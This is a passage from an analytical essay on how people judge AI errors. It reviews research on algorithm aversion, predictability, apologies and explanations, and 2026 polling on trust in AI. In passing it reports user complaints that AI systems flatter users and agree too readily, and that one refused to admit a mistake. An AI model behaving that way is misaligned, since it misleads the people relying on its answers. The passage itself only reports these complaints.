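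Slovic also argued that an accident matters for what it signals. A train crash that kills many people may change little, because people understand trains and already know that they sometimes crash. A much smaller accident at a nuclear reactor can cause widespread alarm if people see it as a warning of worse accidents to come. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it led to much stricter regulation of American reactors.

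Part of this reaction is sound reasoning. Suppose people keep a mental tally of a technology's successes and failures. Someone who has seen 50 failures in 1,000 uses expects a 5% failure rate, and one more failure raises it to 5.1%. Someone who has seen 1 failure in 20 uses also expects 5%, but one more raises it to 9.5%. The same error should therefore worry people more when the technology is new to them.

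A count of errors cannot explain the effects of dread and control. A passenger may know exactly how safe a driverless taxi is and still prefer to drive, without being mistaken about the facts. A company can reduce unfamiliarity by publishing its safety record, but even with a better record, passengers would still have no control over the car.

With AI, people may also hold one system's failure against other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government services such as calculating unemployment benefits. Participants who learned of an algorithm's failure generalized it to another algorithm more than participants who learned of a person's failure generalized it to another person. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that algorithms are all much the same. They point out that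 this is unlikely to be true of government systems, because agencies use various contractors or build their own. If the finding extends to commercial products, a company with a good safety record could still lose customers because of a competitor's alarming mistake.

### Whether these judgements are a mistake

A sceptic can accept that people react to the kind of error an AI makes and still think they are wrong to do so. The user in the Bayesian example learned a lot from an error on an easy task only because they thought the tool had a 50% chance of being human-like. If they knew that every AI tool was erratic, they would learn no more from that error than from any other.

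At least one popular system was close to the erratic type. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. Its success was uncorrelated with how difficult humans found the problems. Failing an easy problem was therefore no worse a sign than failing a hard one, and anyone who stopped using the system after seeing it fail a simple sum would have given up a tool that did better than the average person. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, strange answers reduced trust more than equally useless but more reasonable ones, which suggests that users do overreact in this way.

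An AI's successes can also mislead people about what else it can do. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94% of the definitions were correct. But after defining a concept correctly, the models failed to produce an example of it about 40% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme but then wrote lines that did not rhyme. A person who gave the same explanation would almost certainly have written lines that rhymed. These models are now obsolete, and newer ones may fail differently, so users cannot safely assume either that an AI errs like a human or that it does not.

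Even if users draw the wrong conclusions from strange errors, they have a practical reason to dislike them, because unpredictable failures take more work to guard against. Suppose the user gives each tool in the Bayesian example 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. On average, the human-like tool makes 22.5 errors and the erratic tool 25. If checking an answer always reveals an error, the user of the human-like tool can check the 50 hard answers and leave only 2.5 errors undetected. The user of the erratic tool would have to check 90 answers to leave as few undetected, which is almost twice as much checking for a similar error rate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that a task is safe to automate only if checking the output is cheap enough. A tool that marked its own doubtful answers would also save work, provided that few of its unmarked answers were wrong.

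Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows how predictability can determine whether a tool is worth using. He compares an AI to a bridge whose pylons are the things it knows, so long spans between pylons are dangerous. Suppose spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, and crossing is worthwhile only if the average span is under 6 metres. Although the spans average 5 metres, people spend 80% of their walk on the long ones, so the span beneath them averages 6.8 metres. Crossing is therefore not worthwhile for people who cannot see the pylons, but those who can see them can use the short spans and avoid the long ones. Similarly, an AI that is too unreliable for general use can still be valuable to users who know where it fails.

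This defence supports a preference for predictable errors, whether or not they are human-like. The planted fault in the battle game was nothing like a human mistake, but players who understood it could avoid it. A company might therefore reduce the harm from strange errors by helping users recognise them, without making its system err more like a person.

Predictability also becomes less valuable as systems improve. If Gans's bridge had twice as many pylons, with spans of 1 and 4 metres, people would still spend 80% of their walk on the longer spans. But the average span beneath them would be only 3.4 metres, and they could cross safely without knowing where the pylons were.

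## The view that people judge machine errors more harshly than human ones

If people give up on a machine sooner than on a person who makes the same mistakes equally often, neither the number nor the kind of errors fully explains why. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, give the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and gets to work 20 minutes late. Most drivers would forgive themselves for this, but many would stop trusting a satnav that had made the same mistake. If people do judge machine errors more harshly, a company whose AI only matches human performance will still face rejection, whichever errors the company removes.

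### Betting on a model or a person

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,367 participants. In three of them, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read a past applicant's details, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates on a combination of grades, respect from fellow students and career success. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. In the other two experiments, participants predicted how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers.

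In four of the experiments, participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made practice predictions and saw the right answer after each, another saw the model's predictions with the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. The remaining experiment used only the group that did both. Everyone then bet on either the human or the model. In the first experiment, participants chose either their own predictions or the model's, but not a mix, to determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

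In all four experiments that compared the groups, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Seeing the human perform did not significantly reduce bets on the human. Yet the model was more accurate throughout, with the humans' average error 15–29% larger in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Of the 741 participants who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better. Even they bet on the model less often than participants who had not seen it perform, although this difference was not significant in the smaller airline experiment (p = 0.11).

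People's reluctance to give up their own judgement cannot explain all of this. In the last experiment, participants chose between the model and another person, and they were still less likely to choose the model after seeing it perform.

The first experiment also recorded participants' beliefs about the model and about themselves. The actual figures below are based on the average bonuses each would have earned out of a possible $10, which were $1.78 for the model and $1.38 for the participants.

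| Share of predictions within 5 percentiles of the truth | Model | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by the group with no practice | 47% | 37% |
| Expected by the group that saw both perform | 37% | 32% |
| Actual | 18% | 14% |

People without practice were far too optimistic about the model, so practice made participants' opinion of it more accurate. Those who saw both the model's performance and their own still expected the model to do better, by about the right margin, so on average they had good reason to bet on it. But across the experiments, participants who had seen the model perform bet on the human most of the time. Even among those who were equally confident in the two, most chose the human. Many people seem to want a machine to be clearly better than a human before they will choose it.

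The size of the errors still matters. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports two experiments in which the aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human's got larger. The all-or-nothing bet probably mattered too. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can always edit an answer or ignore part of it.

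### Why a machine's mistake might count for more

Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants in every group thought the model was more likely than a human to make a perfect prediction. This counts against a popular explanation, that people want perfection and might bet on a human because they think a human has a better chance of getting an answer exactly right, even if the machine is better on average. In the larger airline experiment, the effect persisted among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect. Of these, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

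Another version of the explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and feel let down when they aren't. Expectations were unrealistic in the larger airline experiment. Participants without practice thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would get 17 right themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. Those who had seen the model perform expected only 15 from it, and those who had seen only their own results expected 8 from themselves. Both expectations fell by about half, but the expectation for the model fell by more states because it started higher.

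There is still little evidence of disappointment. In the smaller airline experiment, participants who had seen the model perform said on average that it had done about as well as they expected, although they may have misremembered their expectations. Seeing AI perform can even improve people's opinion of it when that opinion starts low. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) describes a study in which people felt more positive about AI's ethical advice once they saw how good it could be.

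People may also think that a machine will keep making the same mistake. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but these questions were exploratory and cannot show that the belief changed anyone's bet. If the belief does matter, a machine that visibly corrects itself should regain people's trust. In a 2020 conference poster, *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic*, Sun and Cryder compared an algorithm and a human judge who made the same error and then corrected it. Participants continued to trust the algorithm but lost confidence in the human. A second study, in which 761 participants read scenarios from six domains, had consistent results. Perhaps people expect a software fix to be permanent but expect a person to make the mistake again.

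A belief that machines cannot learn may also explain why people hold one system's failure against others. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in different settings, each comparing reactions to an AI's error and a similar human error. People generalised more broadly from the AI's error, apparently because they saw AI as inflexible and unable to learn from mistakes. This agrees with Longoni, Cian and Kyung's earlier finding about government algorithms.

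People who generalise from one machine's error to other machines are often right when the machines are the same product. If a driverless car fails to recognise a white lorry, every car running the same software may do so too, whereas one driver's lapse reveals little about other drivers, so the same mistake is worse news when a machine makes it. To that extent, people who judge machines more harshly are judging errors by what they reveal. The inference is much weaker between products from different companies, although companies that train their models in similar ways may produce similar faults.

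### Machines as the unusual choice

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, propose that people judge whichever option is newer more harshly, which in most studies of algorithm aversion is the machine. To separate the effect of being new from that of being a machine, they ran two studies with 1,199 participants in which the algorithm was sometimes the established method.

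In the first study, participants read about a college that had used either a human admissions officer or a computer program for the past ten years. About 85% of colleges were said to rely on the same method. Participants then read about a test in which either the human or the program tried to identify the 30 students out of 100 who had failed to graduate, and missed 16 of them. The second study used a similar scenario about quality control at a loudspeaker factory, where the human or the program missed 12 of 30 faulty speakers. The table shows how many participants still recommended the human or program that had made the errors.

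| Who made the errors | College, as usual method | College, as newcomer | Factory, as usual method | Factory, as newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 55% | 18% | 48% | 7% |
| Algorithm | 19% | 11% | 31% | 6% |

When humans were the usual method at the college, 55% of people recommended the human after it made errors, and 11% recommended the algorithm after the same errors. When algorithms were the usual method, the figures were 18% and 19%, so the bias disappeared. At the factory the bias reversed, with 7% recommending the human and 31% the algorithm. Tariq and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like dislike of algorithms is dislike of any method other than the usual one.

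Convention does not explain everything, though. Each column of the table compares a human and an algorithm of equal standing. When each was the usual method, the erring algorithm did much worse than the erring human at the college and somewhat worse at the factory. When each was new, the algorithm did slightly worse at the college, and the two did about equally badly at the factory.

Participants also rated how serious and worrying the errors were, on a scale from 1 to 6. They rated the algorithm's errors as worse than the human's, but making the algorithm the usual method narrowed the gap from 0.78 to 0.31 points at the college and from 0.69 to 0.23 at the factory. At the college, the gap narrowed mostly because participants judged the human more harshly. The human's rating rose from 4.23 to 4.60, while the algorithm's fell only from 5.01 to 4.91.

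The studies used hypothetical stories and were not preregistered. Participants were also not told how the alternative method would have done on the test, and they could reasonably have guessed that a method 85% of colleges use is probably better. Their preference for the usual method may therefore be partly an inference about error rates.

Still, other research suggests that the setting matters. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23, but changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm had an effect of 0.55. One of the approaches they consider most promising is telling people how many others have found the algorithm useful, which is close to telling them it is a normal choice.

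### Apologies and excuses

An AI company can also try to limit the damage after an error. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of two experiments, describes a test of apologies. Participants estimated weights or scored attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The advisor gave accurate estimates, then a badly wrong one, and then either apologised or said nothing. When the advisor apologised, the weight participants gave its advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. By these figures, a human would have suffered about three quarters of the AI's loss. Participants' stated confidence did not show this difference.

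A simple apology from the AI did not restore reliance. On the weight task, participants returned to the AI's advice more readily if it blamed the information it had been given, which had not included similar images, than if it admitted that it did not yet support some features of the image. Between humans, accepting the blame generally works better after a failure of competence. The summary suggests that people assume an AI's competence is fixed, so they would expect more errors from an AI that admits a limitation. But the two excuses are similar, because a gap in an AI's training data is also a limitation of the AI.

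In other experiments, people responded better to agents that accepted blame. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, 193 participants played an investment game with advice from an AI agent, and a human-like agent regained more trust by taking responsibility than by blaming outside causes. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* found that agents seemed more intelligent and likeable when they accepted blame than when they shifted it to others. However, that study had only 37 participants, and it measured their opinions of the agents rather than their reliance on the agents' advice.

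The evidence for explanations is more consistent. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Fowler, Gill and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to compare formulaic, empathetic and explanatory apologies from a chatbot. People generally preferred the explanatory ones, but had no clear preference after hallucinations. In an experiment with 261 participants described by TU Dortmund, explanations and human-like responses restored trust about equally well after a chatbot failed, but explanations led more people to keep using it. An honest explanation can also help users predict the next error, whereas a false excuse might lead them to rely on the system again for the tasks where it is most likely to fail.

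### Evidence of equal or gentler treatment

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from other people across a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks, a pattern they called "algorithm appreciation". This is compatible with algorithm aversion, because someone can prefer an algorithm's advice at first and still abandon it sooner after a mistake than they would a person's. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had more confidence in the model than in the human before they saw the model perform.

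In some settings people show no preference between humans and algorithms. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants evaluated answers to economic questions and were given varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

People may judge a machine less harshly than a human when the failure is a moral one. Tariq and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Bigman and colleagues whose title gives its main finding, *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*. This is perhaps because people see a bad motive in an employer who rejects women out of prejudice, but may not attribute a motive to a program that also rejects them. People who feel less outrage could still find the program's decisions unjust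 and want it gone. Dolan (2026), however, in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, reports experiments in which more than 6,000 participants gave up their own money to punish unfair treatment, and punished machines as often as humans.

People can also be worse at correcting an error when they think a machine made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, which they attributed to either a human or an AI. Parker (2026) reports in *Humans Monitoring AI* that the unfairness remaining after the experts' review was 22% greater when they thought the score came from an AI.

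The broadest evidence comes from *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), which combined 440 results from two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans, by 0.21 standard deviations. If both sets of responses follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen response to AI would be less favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. The aversion was weaker in more realistic studies. It also declined over time, especially in judgements of performance and competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years.

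However, this average covers many responses to AI, including those of people who have seen no error. The penalty for a mistake could be larger and last longer. In Tariq and colleagues' studies, the difference in how seriously people took identical errors by humans and algorithms was about 0.7 standard deviations at the college and 0.8 at the factory when humans were the usual method, compared with about 0.3 at both when algorithms were.

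### Chatbots in daily use

None of these experiments followed daily chatbot users and compared their reactions to the chatbot's mistakes with their reactions to a colleague's. But the likely causes of the double standard should be weaker for these users. Many of them already routinely use a chatbot to draft emails or look things up. They have seen it make many mistakes, so one more should not change their opinion much, and they can correct an answer without giving up the tool. Their alternative is often a search engine or their own memory, since most people do not have an expert to ask about every small question.

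Familiarity with a machine can even lead people to judge its errors less harshly than human ones. In *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, an interview study of people with AI companions, a woman called Sabrina says she forgives ChatGPT for forgetting things more readily than she forgives her husband. She knows what the program can remember, so its lapses don't surprise her, but when her husband forgets something, she thinks he wasn't paying attention. She is only one user, and an atypical one because she has a romantic AI partner, but her reasoning could apply to any familiar tool with predictable faults.

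For routine tasks, a reasonable guess is that the remaining penalty for machine errors is at most the 0.3 standard deviations that Tariq and colleagues found when algorithms were the usual method, and it may be zero. It is probably larger where people would normally turn to a professional. The Copenhagen radiology staff tolerated fewer errors from AI than from humans, and Zehnle and colleagues found more negative responses to AI in transport and public safety than in business. The same person may therefore forgive a chatbot for a bad restaurant tip but not for a wrong drug dose, even if they would have forgiven a doctor for the same mistake.

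## The view that opinion of AI depends mainly on things other than its errors

The fourth view of acceptance is that people notice and complain about AI's errors, but their overall attitude depends mainly on whether AI will take their jobs, who controls it, whether it will treat them as individuals and whether they trust the companies behind it. Similarly, commuters may complain most about late trains, but their views on who should own the railway may depend on politics or ticket prices.

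If AI systems stopped making mistakes, people would still have most of these worries. They would probably worry more about jobs, because an employer can replace more workers with a system that makes no mistakes. If this view is right, fixing errors could even make AI less popular.

### What Claude users complain about

The largest set of complaints comes from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot Claude to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. They described their hopes for AI, then any ways it could develop that would go against those hopes or their values. Claude sorted the answers into categories, and one person's answer could fall into several.

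Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3% and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. Smaller groups thought AI was too restricted (11.7%) or flattered users and agreed with them too readily (10.8%). But concern about jobs and the economy best predicted a person's overall attitude to AI.

The most common complaint about AI can matter less to people's opinion of it than a rarer one. Suppose that 65% of people who complain about unreliability view AI positively, compared with 68% of everyone else, and that 50% of people who worry about jobs view it positively, compared with 72% of everyone else. These figures are invented, but both pairs fit Anthropic's finding that 67% of interviewees viewed AI positively. People who worry about jobs would then be 22 percentage points less likely than everyone else to view AI positively, while people who complain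 about unreliability would be only 3 points less likely.

The regional results show a similar pattern. In North America, 24.6% of interviewees worried about jobs and the economy, and 34.5% did not view AI positively. In sub-Saharan Africa, the figures were 18.2% and 24.2%. Across all 12 regions, the correlation between these two percentages is about 0.73. But rich and poor regions differ in many other ways, including how often people already encounter AI at work.

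Experience of errors also seems compatible with a good opinion of AI. The most common complaint was unreliability, which some 37% of interviewees described as harming decisions, and 79% of those had experienced it themselves. Economic displacement is the concern that best predicts attitudes, but it is mostly an expectation, since only about a fifth of the people who raised it had seen it first-hand. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliability, but lawyers were also the group most likely to say that AI had helped them make better decisions.

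When people complained about errors, they often described the kind of error. An employee in Brazil had to take photos to convince an AI that it was wrong, and compared it to a person who "wouldn't admit their mistake". A researcher in the United States received answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways". Another American said that an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong imposes a permanent "fact-check tax", because its user has to treat everything as suspect. These complaints about confident errors suggest that the kind of error affects how people feel about using a tool, even if it has less effect on their opinion of AI in general. Anthropic picked the quotations with Claude's help, so they can't show how common such complaints are.

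Errors may affect opinion of AI more than these interviews suggest. Almost everyone who regularly uses a chatbot meets errors, so meeting them can't explain why some people like AI more than others do, but all of them might like it much better if the errors stopped. The categories also split complaints about how AI behaves into unreliability, over-restriction and flattery, and put the "fact-check tax" under misinformation. A single category for all of these might have predicted attitudes better. Claude judged both the concerns and the overall attitude from the same transcript, so it could have rated a person's attitude lower partly because they spoke gloomily about jobs.

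The sample is a bigger problem. Anthropic was studying its own customers, and people who had given up on Claude because of its mistakes were unlikely to accept the invitation. Errors do seem to keep some people away from chatbots. For the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 2,502 American adults who don't use chatbots why not. Some 45% said a major reason was "I don't trust them to give accurate information". More people gave lack of interest (60%) or worries about their personal information (54%) as a major reason, but 45% is still a large share if errors matter little to opinion of AI.

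### Capability and personal treatment

Experiments that compare AI with humans avoid some of these problems. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The researchers proposed that people prefer AI to a human only if AI seems better at the task and the task doesn't seem to require personal treatment. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a response to AI would be more favourable than one to a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

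MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. They are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even though it does these things at least as well as humans, because they want a diagnosis or recommendation that fits them personally. The same program, with the same error rate and the same kinds of error, can also get different reactions from different people. A recruiter may see ranking CVs as an impersonal job that AI does better, while the applicants see it as very personal.

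The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports the results for each combination of the two conditions. The table shows them after the researchers removed eight outliers. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI.

| | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

For impersonal tasks, people's opinion of an AI that seems more capable than humans was 0.74 standard deviations higher than their opinion of one that seems less capable, which is a large difference. For personal tasks, greater capability did not improve their opinion. The four cells contain different tasks, which could account for some of this contrast, but it suggests that the fourth view is right about therapy and job interviews and wrong about sales forecasts. A company that sells forecasting software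 has good reason to think that reducing the software's errors would make it more popular, if customers notice the improvement.

Even for personal tasks, the results may depend on errors. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Lu says that people feel AI can't grasp their personal situations and want a doctor who can see them as distinct from other people. A patient who feels this way may expect the program to get their own diagnosis wrong, however accurate it is on average. That would be a worry about which cases the program gets wrong, and so about its error profile. To separate this worry from a wish to be treated as an individual, an experimenter would have to tell patients that the program is more accurate than a doctor for people exactly like them, and see whether they still prefer the doctor.

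Some evidence also suggests that worry about jobs affects opinion of AI. The preference for AI was stronger in countries with low unemployment. Lu's explanation is that people who worry about being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it. However, a comparison between countries can't rule out other explanations, and aversion was also stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

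Results varied widely around these averages. For tasks that met both conditions, the researchers estimated that 80% of new studies would find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find a mild preference for humans. Independent coders, not the participants, judged how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was. The studies date from 2000 to 2022, so nearly all predate ChatGPT. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion had fallen close to zero in the most recent years, so an average of −0.50 probably overstates it today.

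### Polls from 2026

Polls of representative samples include people who avoid AI or have given it up. The table shows five questions put to American adults in 2026. They come from the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll (2026) and AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026).

| Poll and sample | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
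|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February, 5,119 adults | Will AI's impact on society over the next 20 years be positive or negative? | 16% | 40% |
| Pew, February, 5,119 adults | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | 8% (a great deal or quite a bit) | 59% (not too much or none) |
| Quinnipiac, March, 1,397 adults | How much of the time can you trust the information generated by AI? | 21% (most or almost all of the time) | 76% (only some of the time or hardly ever) |
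| Pew, June, 3,488 adults | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 9% (more excited than concerned) | 52% (more concerned than excited) |
| AP-NORC, July–August, 1,036 adults | How confident are you that information from AI is reliable and factual? | 9% (extremely or very) | 49% (not very or not at all) |

(The questions are slightly shortened, and the middle answers are left out.)

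Americans therefore have a low opinion of AI's answers, its makers and its likely effect on society. The polls can't show which of these opinions causes the others, but changes over time offer some evidence. According to AP-NORC (2026), confidence in information from AI has improved since 2024. If errors determined what people think of AI in general, concern should have fallen over the same period, but in Pew's surveys it was 51% in 2024 and 52% in 2026. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%.

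The changes by age are more revealing.

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 and 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39%, 55% | 61%, 73% |
| 30–49 | 47%, 51% | 66%, 74% |
| 50–64 | 56%, 47% | 69%, 72% |
| 65 and over | 59%, 59% | 58%, 63% |

Concern and the expectation of job losses both grew most among young adults, and all four age groups rank in the same order on the two increases. This would happen by chance only 1 time in 24, but each group's margin of error is several points, so another sample could easily have produced a different order. Young adults are also the heaviest users of chatbots. In Pew's February survey, 66% of people under 30 used them, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults presumably encounter more errors too, which could also have contributed to their growing concern.

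Job losses also came first when pollsters gave people a list of possible harms. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which it did in November and December 2025. Of those surveyed, 64% were worried about job losses, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts.

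Some opposition to AI has nothing to do with its errors. For example, some people object to the electricity AI uses, and a chatbot would need just as much if it never made a mistake. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65% of the people in the Quinnipiac poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use.

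But Anthropic's survey also contains good evidence against the fourth view. Respondents rated how well AI could perform 14 workplace tasks and how much they wanted it involved in each task in their own jobs. The better they thought AI was at a task, the more willing they were to use it. How good a worker or a tool seems depends largely on its errors, so people's willingness to use AI at work probably depends on its errors too. Still, even for the tasks that respondents thought AI did best, such as research and data analysis, nearly half wanted no AI in their own work.

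### Why people use AI that they distrust

More than a billion people use AI, and its use has kept growing even where trust is low. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that the share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in the Quinnipiac poll between April 2025 and March 2026, while trust in its information hardly changed.

Many people who have used AI also distrust it, so distrust among non-users can explain at most part of why AI is both widely used and widely distrusted. In the Quinnipiac poll, 27% of adults had never used AI, while 76% trusted its information only some of the time or hardly ever. Even if everyone who had never used AI distrusted it, at least 49% of adults must have used it and distrusted it, or about two thirds of those who had tried it.

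A better explanation is that people can benefit from a tool they don't trust very much, as long as they can check its work. Suppose a task takes 10 minutes by hand, and asking an AI and checking the answer takes 2. If the answer is wrong, the user has wasted 2 minutes and does the task by hand. The AI saves time on average if it is right more than 20% of the time. Suppose instead that the user can't check, and that each mistake takes 100 minutes to fix later. Even if asking takes no time, the AI has to be right more than 90% of the time to save time on average. Someone who thinks AI is right half the time should therefore use it for the first kind of task and not the second. That person could truthfully tell a pollster that they trust AI "only some of the time", which was the most common answer in the Quinnipiac poll, at 49%.

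In the AP-NORC poll, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate. But people can judge many of the things they ask for, such as a draft email or a picture, just by looking at them. Most users also feel they benefit. In Pew's February survey, 61% of chatbot users said chatbots made them more productive, and only 9% said the opposite.

Worries about society explain even less about personal use, because one person who stops using AI won't save anybody's job. Workers who fear that AI will replace them may even use it more, to keep up with their colleagues. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it at all. Either using AI reassures people or people who dislike what it might do avoid it, and a single survey can't show which.

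Distrust of AI companies hasn't stopped people from using AI. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in these companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, while the share who said they used chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, though Pew changed the wording of the question about use. Distrust seems to matter more for what people want governments to do. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Among people who used AI every day both at work and at home, 74% did, even though they trusted AI companies more than the general public did.

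The fourth view therefore explains people's opinion of AI and their political support for it much more convincingly than it explains their use of it. An AI company could improve its product and gain customers but still face voters who want to stop its next data centre.

### How to measure the effect of errors on opinion

Researchers could test the fourth view better by surveying the same people over time. They would first ask about specific errors: the task, whether the system sounded sure, how the user found out and what harm the error did. Several months later, they would ask the same people whether they still used AI and whether they supported its use in hospitals, schools or government. If the fourth view is correct, the opinions of people who had experienced a serious error should change about as much as those of people who had not.

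Existing surveys come fairly close to this. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it can question the same people again. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers surveys on AI use from April, August and November 2025, but only the November survey included a question about trust in AI's information, so the report can't show whether distrust leads people to use AI less later.

Researchers would have to account for how much each person uses AI. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, somebody who asks it 50 questions a week gets two or three wrong answers a week, while somebody who asks two gets about one every ten weeks. The first person probably uses AI more because they like it more. Researchers who simply compared people who had met many errors with people who had met few could therefore conclude that errors make AI popular. It would help to compare each person's later opinion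 with their earlier one, and to count errors per question asked.

An experiment would be even more reliable. A company could randomly give some users a version that abstains when it is unsure, like System B, and the others a version that always answers, like System A. After a few months, an independent pollster would ask both groups, including people who had stopped using the product, for their opinions of it and of AI in general. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for AI from 40% to 45%, the pollster would need answers from about 1,500 people in each group, a tiny fraction of any popular chatbot's users.

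## Whether the kind of error matters when the number is the same

To test whether people care only about the number of errors, experimenters can keep that number fixed and vary something else, such as how hard the failed tasks are, whether the errors are misses or false alarms, how much danger they cause, or when they happen. In most of these experiments, the kind of error changed people's opinions, but its effect on their behavior is less clear.

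### Failing at something easy

In an early test in 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had participants search for targets with an automated aid that missed some targets on either the easy trials or the difficult ones. Participants whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they presumably needed it most, and performed worse overall as a result. Anthis and colleagues cite a similar finding by Papenmeier and colleagues, whose participants thought a predictive model was less accurate when it failed on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible".

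Dreyfuss and Raux measured the size of this effect with their school mathematics problems. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a very hard problem, saw it succeed or fail at a different one, and then revised their estimate. About 9% of people get the easy problems that ChatGPT failed wrong, compared with 77% for the hard ones. In the researchers' regression, failing an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. When participants judged another person instead of ChatGPT, the gap was about 11 points. Difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded, since solving a hard problem raised the estimate by about 13 points more than solving an easy one.

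Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with real conversations from Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to one the website has already answered, so its mistakes are good answers to the wrong question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install it in the car, or on the best brand of baby food. The researchers chose pairs of answers that other parents had rated equally useless, but in which one mistake seemed much more reasonable than the other.

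The 905 participants read three helpful answers from a chatbot and then two useless ones. Half of the participants saw reasonable mistakes in the useless answers, and the rest saw unreasonable ones. Trust fell 75% further after the unreasonable mistakes. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 39% of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes and 49% of the others (p = 0.005). Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it. With so few users, the effect on later use is uncertain (p = 0.045), but the choice of link is good evidence that unreasonable mistakes put people off.

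### Paying for a tool that fails at something easy

Anthis and colleagues expected to find the same thing when money was at stake. They showed 577 American adults a tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then used the random-price method described earlier to bid for the chance to earn $0.50 by using the tool on each of eight new diagrams.

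The table compares the average bids with what the chance would be worth to a risk-neutral person who expected the tool to succeed as often as before.

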